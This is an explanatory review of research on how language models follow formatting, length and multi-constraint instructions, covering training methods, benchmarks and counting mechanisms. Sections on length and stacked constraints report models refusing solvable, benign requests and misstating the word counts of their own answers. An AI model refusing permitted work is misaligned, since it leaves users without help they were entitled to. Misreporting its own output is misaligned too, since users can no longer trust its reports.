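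Leaving out whole categories of constraint gave a less clear result. IFEval scores fell most when training had no length constraints or no keyword constraints, and hardly moved without constraints on format or on upper and lower case. But the starting model already scored 94.2 on IFEval's format constraints, compared with 68.6 on length, so it had much less room to improve on format. The result is therefore weak evidence that format can be learned from other kinds of constraint.

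The form of the conversation had a large effect. Some training prompts put the request and its constraint in one message. Others first showed an answer to the request and then asked the model to rewrite it to meet a constraint. On the ordinary one-message version of IFBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 after training on one-message prompts, 34.7 after training on rewriting prompts, and 54.8 after training on a mix of the two. The changed-directive test suggests that rewriting prompts may help in the mix because they contain an answer without the constraint and ask for the same content with it, which shows the model more directly what the directive is supposed to change.

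Finally, the team applied RLVR to base models that had never been through instruction tuning:

| Model family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B / Tülu 3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

In all three families, the base model ended up slightly worse on IFEval and better on IFBench. This doesn't mean that instruction tuning harms carry-over, because the base models used a template that had them reason in writing before answering, and they could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. A model that can draft an answer and count its words before giving it has a clear advantage on IFBench. The result does show that SFT on instruction–response pairs isn't necessary for following new constraints, although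 the base models trained without it were much worse at answering general requests.

### Why copying a good response may teach less

In SFT, the number of bullets accounts for a tiny part of the loss on a response, as calculated earlier. SFT also includes no examples of failure, so when a response has three bullets, only the token that ends the message trains the model not to add a fourth.

In RLVR, the reward depends only on whether a response meets the constraint. The 16 responses also differ in wording, order and detail, but the effects of those differences should mostly cancel out across many prompts. The model writes the responses itself, so training corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

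DPO falls between the two. Each pair includes a response that fails to follow the directive, but the two responses can also differ in many ways unrelated to it. Pyatkin and colleagues took their DPO responses from five models, whose rates of meeting every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama3-8B to 26% for Qwen-72B. The preferred responses were therefore probably Qwen's more often than Llama's, and a model could lower its DPO loss partly by learning to write more like Qwen.

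Published comparisons support parts of this account. In the AutoIF results, online DPO beat offline DPO in every pairing in the table, which fits the point about a model's own attempts. The margin was often small, however. With GPT-4 as supervisor, it was 0.2 points on IFEval and 1.3 on FollowBench.

Peng and colleagues tested whether a model could already produce compliant responses after SFT alone. They sampled up to 64 responses per IFEval prompt from Tülu 3 after SFT and from another model of similar size. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response was more than 20 percentage points higher than the share that a single response satisfied. RLVR can make these successes more frequent, but it can't reward something the model never writes. SFT can introduce a form that the model would hardly ever produce, which may be why the VFF models needed SFT before DPO helped much.

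Their reinforcement learning then raised Tülu 3's strict IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5. The training data had only five broad kinds of constraint. Code checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model checked content and style. Scores rose for most of IFEval's constraint types, including some absent from training. There was no clear gain on constraints about how a response starts or ends, and steering also failed to produce a fixed ending.

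In one ablation, Peng and colleagues switched off the code checks, so that the reward depended only on the reasoning model's assessment of content and style. The IFEval score still rose nearly eight points, to 76.2, although the reward no longer covered length, format or keywords. This suggests that rewarding a model for following one sort of constraint also makes it follow others. But any reasonable kind of reinforcement learning might have improved this model, since it had been through SFT only. A control with a reward unrelated to constraints would help distinguish between these explanations.

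Ye and colleagues also have some evidence about the mechanism. They compared their models' parameters before and after RLVR and found the largest relative changes in the attention modules, spread fairly evenly across layers. In a few example prompts, phrases such as "5 words" also had more influence on the output after training. If training makes a model attend more to constraint words in general, it should also comply better with new constraints. But the changes in attention may not be what improved compliance, and a handful of examples is too few to tell how common the effect is.

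### The controlled comparison

Pyatkin and colleagues ran the fairest test of DPO against RLVR, using the same 31,751 prompts and checking functions for both. For DPO, they paired a response that met every constraint with a response that broke at least one. The rows without constraint training repeat the scores given earlier.

| Starting model | Training on the constraint prompts | IFEval | IFBench |
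|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | RLVR | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | RLVR | 89.7 | 30.6 |

RLVR scored higher than DPO in all four comparisons. Its lead was nine or ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training set, but only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, which tests new constraints. With 300 prompts, 1.3 points is about four prompts, and a score near 30 has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. So RLVR is clearly better at teaching the constraints in the training data, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it carries over better to new ones. DPO's gains on IFBench were about as large as its gains on IFEval, or larger.

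The RLVR model in this comparison scored only 30.6 on IFBench, while the team's best Tülu model scored 44.6. Easier training prompts may explain much of the difference. To build DPO pairs, the team had to discard every prompt that none of the five models had answered correctly, and the models tended to fail on the same hard prompts. Of the fully correct responses, 54% answered prompts with one constraint and only 2% answered prompts with five. RLVR doesn't need a correct response in advance, so outside this comparison it could also train on the hard prompts.

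If so, RLVR's main advantage for new constraints may be the data it can use, more than how it updates the model. An experiment could test this by comparing RLVR on the easy prompts with RLVR on an equally large sample of all prompts, keeping everything else the same.

None of these 2025 studies trained SFT and RLVR on the same constraint prompts. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) released 910 university-level science problems for use in both. Its constraints are very different from IFEval's. A solution may have to state its assumptions, check its units or use a particular numerical method, and it must show explicit evidence of having done so. Fine-tuning on this material improved IFEval by 2.8%, a small but interesting case of carry-over from scientific requirements to constraints like banned commas. The figure doesn't separate SFT from reinforcement learning, so the explanation that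 copying good responses generalises less remains plausible, with only indirect support.

### Do models overfit to IFEval?

Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints. When they published IFBench in mid-2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on it, while many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval. OpenAI's o3 was the only leading model in their comparison that outscored the models they had trained on constraints.

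The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. Some of it must come from difficulty, because the team deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has practised neither.

Nvidia generated training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's own list, according to the model's report. In experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, adding more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data raised IFEval scores but made much less difference on IFBench. Training on constraints with different values from those in the test lowered IFEval scores. A high IFEval score can therefore overstate how well a model will handle other types of directive.

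It is less certain that the claim still describes leading models, because the scores are from mid-2025 and developers have since replaced the models tested. Newer models may have closed the gap, but a high IFBench score would now be ambiguous evidence of that, because developers can train on its published constraint types as they did on IFEval's. A cleaner test would use new constraints that are about as hard as IFEval's, such as banning semicolons where IFEval bans commas. A model that had learned to treat directives as conditions should do about equally well on both sets of constraints.

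## Why are length, counts and focus harder than layout?

Models meet some constraints more often than others, and practice is only part of the reason. A model has to get only one token right to open an answer with a bullet. It has to track how much it has written to produce exactly 100 words, and finish a sentence at the right point. It has to avoid an excluded subject in every sentence.

### What an exact count requires

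Users count words, but models write tokens, and the number of tokens is only a rough guide to the number of words. A common word is usually one token, a rare word may be several, and most punctuation marks take a token each. The model also has to compare its running total with the target and plan an ending. If it starts a long clause at word 90 of 100, then at word 97 there may be no sensible way to finish in exactly three words. The training signal for the number is also weak, as the earlier calculation for bullet counts showed.

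Small errors in the running total matter much more for some directives than for others. Suppose a model stops when its own estimate reaches the length it is aiming for, and that the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ words. The chance of hitting an exact target is then about

P(exact) = P(|Z| < 0.5/σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This gives 38% if σ is 1 and 8% if σ is 5. With the same error of 5 words, a model that aims for 100 words lands between 90 and 110 about 96% of the time. If the directive is "at most 100 words", the model can aim for 90 and comply 98% of the time.

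### How models keep track of length

Models do track length internally, at least approximately. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. No directive stated the width, so the model had to infer it from earlier lines. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually broke lines in the right place by the third line.

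In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. To decide, the model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, compares the sum with the line width, and compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed part of this by replacing the part of the hidden state that carries the character count with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line.

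The model represents the character count only approximately, using overlapping features that are each active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. These ranges widen as the count grows. A probe on an early layer was off by about five characters. Comparing the count with the line width also takes several attention heads, because one of them alone gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain.

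Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied user-stated lengths by giving Llama 3.1 70B Instruct prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, nearly all the sentences had exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly above that, and the median error at 24 words was just under four words. Features that become less precise at higher counts, like those in Claude, would produce such errors, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

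When the team patched the hidden state of "-word" from a prompt with a shorter target into one with a longer target, the model gave the final word a much higher probability at the shorter length. This worked only up to layer 18, where three attention heads pass the information to the words of the answer. One head contributes most early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence proceeds and is largest just before the target.

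The same heads also work when the prompt states no length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts a third of about that length. Patching in the ends of two shorter strings made it predict a shorter third. Dunefsky and colleagues also found these heads active in ASCII tables and at the ends of tweets quoted in news articles. A directive on length therefore seems to draw on a mechanism that the model needs anyway to predict text with regular lengths. This fits the view that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but confirming it would require finding the same heads in the base model.

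In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict from a model's hidden states how many tokens of a summary it had written. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's attention output alone explained up to 99% of the variation in that count. Multiplying a few numbers in that output by a negative factor made the summaries longer. Positive factors made them shorter, but only when the prompt gave detailed information about length. These numbers track tokens, so the model would still have to convert tokens to words to follow a directive that sets a length in words.

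The model may also fail to use its count when choosing the next token. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on a counting task. Linear probes could read the count at every depth tested, but the step that produced the answer didn't use it in that form. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also traced failures on a simple counting task to the way information moves through the model. Reporting a count is a different task from stopping at the right point, but a model could fail at either because it doesn't use the count it has.

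### Upper limits, and a way to train for them

In 2024, strong models often broke even a simple upper limit on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) added a maximum word count to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given to the original prompt. The team also measured how often answers to the original prompts exceeded these limits, so the results amount to a changed-directive test.

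| Model | Over the limit, no directive | Over the limit, with directive | Mean words, no directive | Mean words, with directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 277 | 187 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 282 | 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 | 183 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 | 158 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 | 154 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 | 145 |

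GPT-4 Turbo's answers became a third shorter in response to the directive, but half of them were still too long. The much smaller Llama 3 8B complied far more often, so a model's weakness alone doesn't explain why it breaks a limit.

Yuan and colleagues point to the preference data used in training. People and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the prompts in released datasets seldom state a length. Training on this data makes answers longer without teaching the model when they should be short.

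Length-instruction fine-tuning adds the missing length directives to existing preference pairs. If the preferred answer has 200 words and the other has 80, the method makes two new pairs. One has a limit of 210 words, which both answers meet, so the preference stays the same. The other has a limit drawn at random between the two lengths, say 120 words. The 200-word answer breaks this limit, so the 80-word answer becomes the preferred one. If the shorter answer was already preferred, it stays preferred in both new pairs.

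When the preference reverses, both new pairs have the same question and the same two answers, and only the number in the prompt differs. A general bias toward long or short answers can't lower the loss on both pairs, so the model has to use the number.

The team made 5,954 pairs with limits from 3,200 existing pairs. By the rule just described, the preference reversed in 1,894 of the new pairs. The paper gives this figure as 1,083, but that is the number of original pairs in which the preferred answer was already the shorter one.

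The team then trained models with DPO on the old and new pairs together. After training on the original pairs alone, the base version of Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time. A version of DPO that penalises length in general reduced this to 45.0%, and length-instruction fine-tuning reduced it to 7.1%. Without a limit, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 220 words, slightly more than the 211 after ordinary DPO, so it hadn't simply learned to be brief. Its violation rate also stayed below 10% when the team cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original length, although limits under 50 words were rare in training.

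This is good evidence of conditional behaviour, but only for upper limits, which the training and test prompts stated using the same sentence. A model can meet an upper limit by leaving a margin. When a user asked for help with handwriting in at most 20, 40 and 80 words, the tuned Llama 3 8B wrote 12, 31 and 70 words.

### Targets from 16 to 8,192 words

An exact target doesn't allow that margin. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested 26 models on ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words. Each of 360 tasks appeared with every length as an exact target, an upper limit and a lower limit, which makes 10,800 prompts. Half the tasks were in Chinese, where the team counted characters instead of words. For exact targets, the score depends on the relative deviation d = (actual length − target) / target:

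score = 100 × e^(5d) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long.

An answer 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82. Zhang and colleagues penalise short answers more because a user can delete extra text.

Twenty-three of the 26 models averaged below 60 on exact targets. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, missing the target by 13% on average, while GPT-4o scored 49.1 and missed by 31%. Nineteen models scored above 90 on upper limits, but only six did so on lower limits, which can require a very long text.

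Scores also fell as the targets grew. o3-mini stayed above 80 for targets of up to 128 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 81 to 37 between 256 and 2,048 words, and no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. Long inputs lowered scores further for 21 of the models. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

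Miscounting explains some of the failures. Zhang and colleagues had models report the word count at the end of each answer. Models typically exceeded short targets and reported fewer words than they had written, but fell short of long targets and reported more than they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the directive even when its answer had a different length. Users therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it has met a word count.

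At the longest targets, some models ended the text early or refused to write it, sometimes with the explanation that they couldn't produce so much. This became much more common above 4,096 words and on average affected more than 10% of answers at 8,192 words. A base model also refused, so safety training can't be the only cause. Two models with extra training on long texts scored 22 and 32 points higher at 8,192 words than the models they were built from. So part of the problem at that length is that most models rarely write such long texts, regardless of how well they count.

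Reasoning models can draft an answer, count its words and revise it before replying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in its written reasoning, but the method only partly helped it meet a 16-word target and didn't solve the problem for long texts.

### Giving the model a better count

Models are also poor at predicting how long their answers will be. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) found almost no correlation between base models' predictions and the actual lengths, and most fine-tuned models were only slightly better.

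One solution is to put the count in the text. The method in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) interrupts the model after each sentence and inserts the length so far, computed by an ordinary program. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), the prompt tells the model to write a number before every word, counting down from the target, and to stop at zero. The model can get each number by subtracting one from the last, so it doesn't need to keep a running total in its hidden states. Somebody has to remove the numbers afterwards, though.

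Some of the LIFEBench team tried to improve the model's own count instead. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used GRPO with the reward

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

where c is the target and L the actual length. A 90-word answer to a request for 100 words earns 0.9. This partial credit matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. They also trained the model to state the number of words in its own earlier answers. Even an answer that missed its target is useful for this exercise, because a program can supply the true count.

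Reinforcement learning with a length reward and a counting exercise raised scores on three length tests by an average of about 21 points across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. This gain was 4.59 points larger than that of the best reinforcement learning method without the counting exercise, so most of it came from practising with a length reward. The difference suggests that learning to count a finished text helps a model a little with stopping at the requested length.

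### One word count, six phrasings

Compliance also depends on how the user words the directive. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests with targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They phrased the word count in six ways and collected three answers to each prompt from 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A program counted the words in all visible text, including any headings. The table pools results from eleven models, leaving out two Gemini models because of problems with their saved outputs.

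| Phrasing | Exact count | Mean error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |

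Even the best phrasing produced the exact count only half the time. With the plain directive, answers that missed the count were off by between one and two words on average. Llama 3.1 70B's word counts were nearly perfect for sentences of up to ten words, but it could write any sentence that ended in the given word, while the models here had to answer a particular question in the required number of words.

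Negation alone doesn't explain the differences, since the double negative in the last row did as well as the plain directive. In a further test on nine models, a positive phrasing with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") scored 36.7%, compared with 54.9% for the plain directive and 33.8% for the worst phrasing in the table.

The phrasings that did well all contain "exactly N words". Four other avoidance or exclusion phrasings, without those words, scored between 18.7% and 36.9%. Models may therefore respond partly to a familiar string of words, but this is only a hypothesis because the phrasings also differ in length and structure.

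People mostly understood all six phrasings as requiring exactly N words. All five annotators also understood one of the further phrasings, "Your answer should have no length other than N words," as requiring the exact count, but that phrasing reduced models' compliance by 12.2 points.

Testing with only one phrasing can also give a misleading ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain directive and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

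Zhan and colleagues applied the same idea to other constraints. The next table shows results for six models.

| Constraint | Positive wording | Direct prohibition | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| A keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Valid JSON with the required keys and no other text | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The range was easier than an exact count and less sensitive to wording, as one would expect if many of the misses are small. The keyword rule was much more sensitive to wording. The JSON results show that layout isn't always easy either. Nearly all the failures were outputs that a program couldn't parse, which a single introductory sentence is enough to cause.

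### Keeping to one subject, or leaving one out

A directive about focus, such as "Leave out anything about cost", requires no counting, but it applies to every sentence of the answer. If each sentence has a 2% chance of mentioning cost, a 20-sentence answer avoids the subject only 67% of the time. A bulleted layout is easier to maintain because each bullet makes the next more likely.

The directive "Answer only what I asked" also conflicts with what preference training tends to reward. If raters prefer longer answers, a model will often score better by adding the background or related tips that the directive forbids.

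An exclusion has to name the subject to avoid, and naming it can influence the answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, found a related problem in GPT-3. They treat style, structure and subject as separate types of constraint, and tested the first two. When a style was difficult, GPT-3 often made it the subject. For example, it wrote about funny things without being funny when asked for humor, and about anger when asked to make the reader angry. On a scale from −2 to 2, crowd workers gave its humorous passages an average of −0.11 and its optimistic ones 1.58. A model that handled exclusions the same way would write about the subject it was told to leave out.

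Stolfo and colleagues' steering vector for a banned word also made that word more likely, but a written directive can make a word less likely even when it asks for that word. In the keyword test, 58.9% of answers across seven models left out the keyword when the directive used "avoid" wording to ask for it exactly once, compared with 22.8% when the wording was positive. The models seem to have treated a limit on the word as a ban. Newer models may therefore be fairly good at avoiding a single word but still have difficulty using it only once.

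A ban on a subject is harder to follow and to check. A word search can't check it, as the earlier example about prices showed, so a person or another model has to judge the meaning. The directive may also leave some cases unclear, such as whether a sentence about insurance cover is about cost.

Human judges don't always agree on such questions. Lu and colleagues measured how far their crowd workers agreed on whether a passage fulfilled its stylistic directive, using Krippendorff's alpha:

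α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The result was 0.31, so the workers disagreed 69% as much as they would have by chance. People may agree more about subject than about style, since "is this about cost?" is a more definite question than "is this funny?". But if people often disagree, their ratings are a poor standard for checking a model judge.

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, which makes it harder to measure whether a model follows directives about length and focus. Yuan and colleagues gave one tuned Llama 3 8B different length limits and scored its answers with the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. The score still varied between 23% and 29%. For their own test, they had a program check the limit and used the judge only to compare quality. Compliance and quality are harder to separate for focus, because the judge has to assess both.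 An answer that leaves out a subject as directed is usually shorter and less complete, so a judge asked only to choose the better answer may prefer one that broke the directive.

The changed-directive test can reduce this problem. A model could summarise the same article twice, once covering only cost and once only safety, and a judge could then match each summary to its directive. Length and polish wouldn't help the judge match them, and guessing would be right half the time. A summary could still pass with a stray sentence on the wrong subject, so to confirm that a subject was excluded, the judge would also have to check each sentence.

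## What happens when there are many instructions, or a long conversation?

Requests often contain several directives at once. A user may want a summary in three bullets, under 50 words, in plain English and with no mention of cost, and an answer that meets three of these conditions still fails the request. Suppose a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, and failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. The chance of meeting all *k* constraints is then

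P(all k) = 0.95^k,

which is 60% for ten constraints and 36% for twenty. To meet ten at once 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each of them about 99% of the time.

Some instructions are harder to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested models on texts with up to ten instructions. Given one instruction at a time, GPT-4o always included a title or avoided commas when told to, but got the number of sentences right only 73% of the time. The paper's single-instruction rates imply that, if failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet ten of the easiest compatible instructions together 63% of the time and ten of the hardest 21% of the time.

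A real model can depart from this arithmetic in two ways. It may meet each constraint less often when there are more of them, which lowers the rate at which it meets them all. Its failures may also cluster in the same answers, which raises that rate for a given average. For example, a model that meets all ten constraints in 95 of 100 answers and none in the other five averages 95% per constraint, but it also meets all ten 95% of the time.

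Results on different constraints can cluster because the constraints themselves are related. The pool of constraints in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) includes "at least three bullets" and "exactly five bullets", and any answer that meets the second also meets the first. It also includes "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and no answer can meet both. A fair test therefore has to control which constraints go into the same prompt.

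### Fifteen models and up to twelve constraints

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) defined 36 types of constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding a word or making each sentence longer than the last. Software drew random sets of one to twelve constraints, discarded sets that no text could satisfy, shuffled the order within each set and attached a topic. In one prompt, the model had to write a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, using only words of up to eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

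The 15 models included GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and several Llama models. Averaged over all of them, the success rate on a single constraint in a set of *k* closely followed

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

so each added constraint cut the rate for every constraint by about 8%. At eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, and its joint success fell below 50% at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, that happened at three or fewer.

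GPT-5.5's results show why a test with one constraint is a poor guide to how a model handles many. The table compares two predictions that assume failures are independent. One uses the model's success rate with one constraint, and the other uses its rate at each set size.

| Constraints in the prompt | All met, predicted from the single-constraint rate | Success rate per constraint, observed | All met, predicted from the observed rate |
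|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98.4% | 98% |
| 4 | 94% | 90.5% | 67% |
| 6 | 91% | 85.8% | 40% |
| 8 | 88% | 80.2% | 17% |
| 12 | 82% | 53.0% | below 0.1% |

Based on its single-constraint score, GPT-5.5 should have met all seven constraints 89% of the time, but it did so less than 50% of the time. With six constraints, it met them all at least 50% of the time, which is more than the 40% expected from its actual success rates on individual constraints if those successes were independent.

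If each model's failures at eight constraints were independent, models would satisfy all eight about 1.5% of the time on average, compared with the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. Vasileva calls the excess over independence "synergy", but reports 26 points of it even for prompts with one constraint, which has no other constraint to interact with. The baseline for synergy uses success rates pooled over all set sizes, so it is too low for small sets, and the excess over it isn't evidence that constraints help each other.

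The scores are probably somewhat too low overall. An audit found that the checking program rejected some valid answers, and Vasileva fixed most but not all of the causes.

### Sudden collapse or smooth compounding?

Vasileva describes the fall in joint success as a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change such as water freezing. The study's own formula for joint success is smooth:

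P(all k) = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003.

Apart from the tiny constant, each added constraint multiplies the chance of full success by about 0.69, whether it is the second or the ninth, so no number of constraints is special. The number at which a model drops below 50% depends on the researcher's choice of cutoff, and a 30% cutoff would give a different threshold.

The formula for the success rate per constraint also supports the view that the effect of adding constraints compounds smoothly. Vasileva fitted it to sets of one to eight constraints, and its predictions for sets of nine to twelve were off by no more than 0.2 percentage points on average. But an average over 15 models can hide abrupt drops if they occur at a different number of constraints in each model.

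Some of the strongest models did decline faster at the end. If GPT-5.5 had kept the pace of its first eight constraints, it would have met each constraint about 73% of the time at twelve, but it did so only 53% of the time. Claude 4.7 Opus fell from 66% at eight to 37% at twelve. Large sets may be harder for a model in ways that smaller sets are not. The prompts may also explain the drop, because at twelve constraints the software rejected about 98% of random sets as impossible, leaving an unusual selection. Even in these models, the decline extended over several added constraints, so the data fit smooth compounding, with some acceleration in large sets, better than a phase transition.

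### Which constraints fail, and how

Constraints that apply to one spot or to the choice of a word held up much better than constraints on the shape of the whole text:

| Constraint | Met when alone | Met on average over all set sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Exact number of bullets | 99% | 67% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
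| Exact number of paragraphs, with a minimum length for each | 100% | 40% |

Models could therefore produce a given number of sentences almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but lost much of that ability when they had to handle other demands at the same time.

To find out whether particular constraints interfere, Vasileva measured φ, a correlation between failures on two constraints in the same prompt. It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to occur together, and negative if meeting one constraint tends to mean failing the other. The mean over 601 pairs was only +0.067, and just one pair was below −0.05. The highest values, around 0.5, were for pairs that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, an acrostic that spells a five-letter word needs five sentences, so a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both the acrostic and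 the sentence count.

From this, Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate without interfering with one another. That explains much of the fall in joint success, but not why the success rate for each constraint drops from about 70% to 29%. If constraints had no effect on one another, that rate would stay level. The correlations can miss an effect that lowers every constraint's success at once. Vasileva mentions one possible effect of this kind. Lv and colleagues had found that models spread their attention over parts of an instruction that aren't currently relevant, and that redirecting this attention recovered 6 to 10 points.

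Refusals are one reason failures cluster, because a refusal fails most of the constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, although all of these prompts had a solution. GPT-5.5 refused 17% of the prompts it failed. The Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused under 1%, so when they failed, they nearly always returned a text that looked like an answer but broke at least one condition. A refusal is annoying, but users can see it, whereas they have to check each condition to notice a silent failure.

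The comparison is slightly uneven. Anthropic's content filter blocked 340 prompts for Claude 4.7 Opus, and Vasileva left these out of the scores but counted GPT-5.2's written refusals as failures.

Trying again helped less than one might expect. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and its attempts are independent, five attempts should include a success

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

of the time. In tests on three models, five attempts raised success by up to 22 to 24 points, when independent attempts would have added over 50. The wording differed nearly every time, but the model tended to fail the same prompts again.

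### Hundreds of keywords

Some models can follow far more than twelve instructions if each is simple enough. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, which asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of them, or about 340.

In 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, three of the original models scored within about ten points of their earlier results, while newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving out words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

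The same model, GPT-5.5, satisfied seven of Vasileva's constraints less than half the time. The scoring explains part of this contrast, because a report with 99% of 5,000 keywords still lacks 50 and would fail a test that required them all. The type of instruction explains more, because a model that has written "revenue" still meets that constraint after adding "logistics", whereas an extra sentence can break a sentence count, a word limit and an acrostic at once. Arize's results are good evidence that models can keep track of a long list, but weak evidence that they could obey 2,000 different rules, as the company partly concedes. Arize also published the results as a blog post, before writing a formal paper.

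The newer models also failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused prompts whose words happened to form alarming combinations, so Arize had to remove words from the vocabulary and retry. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the report was impractical. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

The order of instructions seems to matter more in long lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found a bias towards earlier instructions. In Vasileva's sets of up to twelve, a constraint's position barely correlated with success, and the direction of the small effect varied with the size of the set. But Vasileva cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which reordering the constraints changed performance by up to 25%. A random shuffle can miss some effects of order, such as a benefit from putting the hardest constraint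 first when position has no effect on constraints in general.

### Chains and conditions

All these tests join constraints with "and". ComplexBench (2024) also covers other structures, which Vasileva lists as chain, selection and nesting. "Summarise the article, then translate the summary" is a chain, in which a mistake in the first step carries over to the second. "If the article contains figures, use a table; otherwise use three bullets" is a selection. Nesting puts one structure inside another, such as a chain within one branch of a selection.

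A selection requires the model to identify the right branch and then carry it out. If it identifies the right branch 90% of the time and then carries it out 95% of the time, it complies about 86% of the time. It also has to ignore the other branch, even when that branch contains the words "three bullets". A model that had only learned to produce bullets whenever the prompt mentions them would often fail, so selections are a good test of whether a model treats a directive as a condition.

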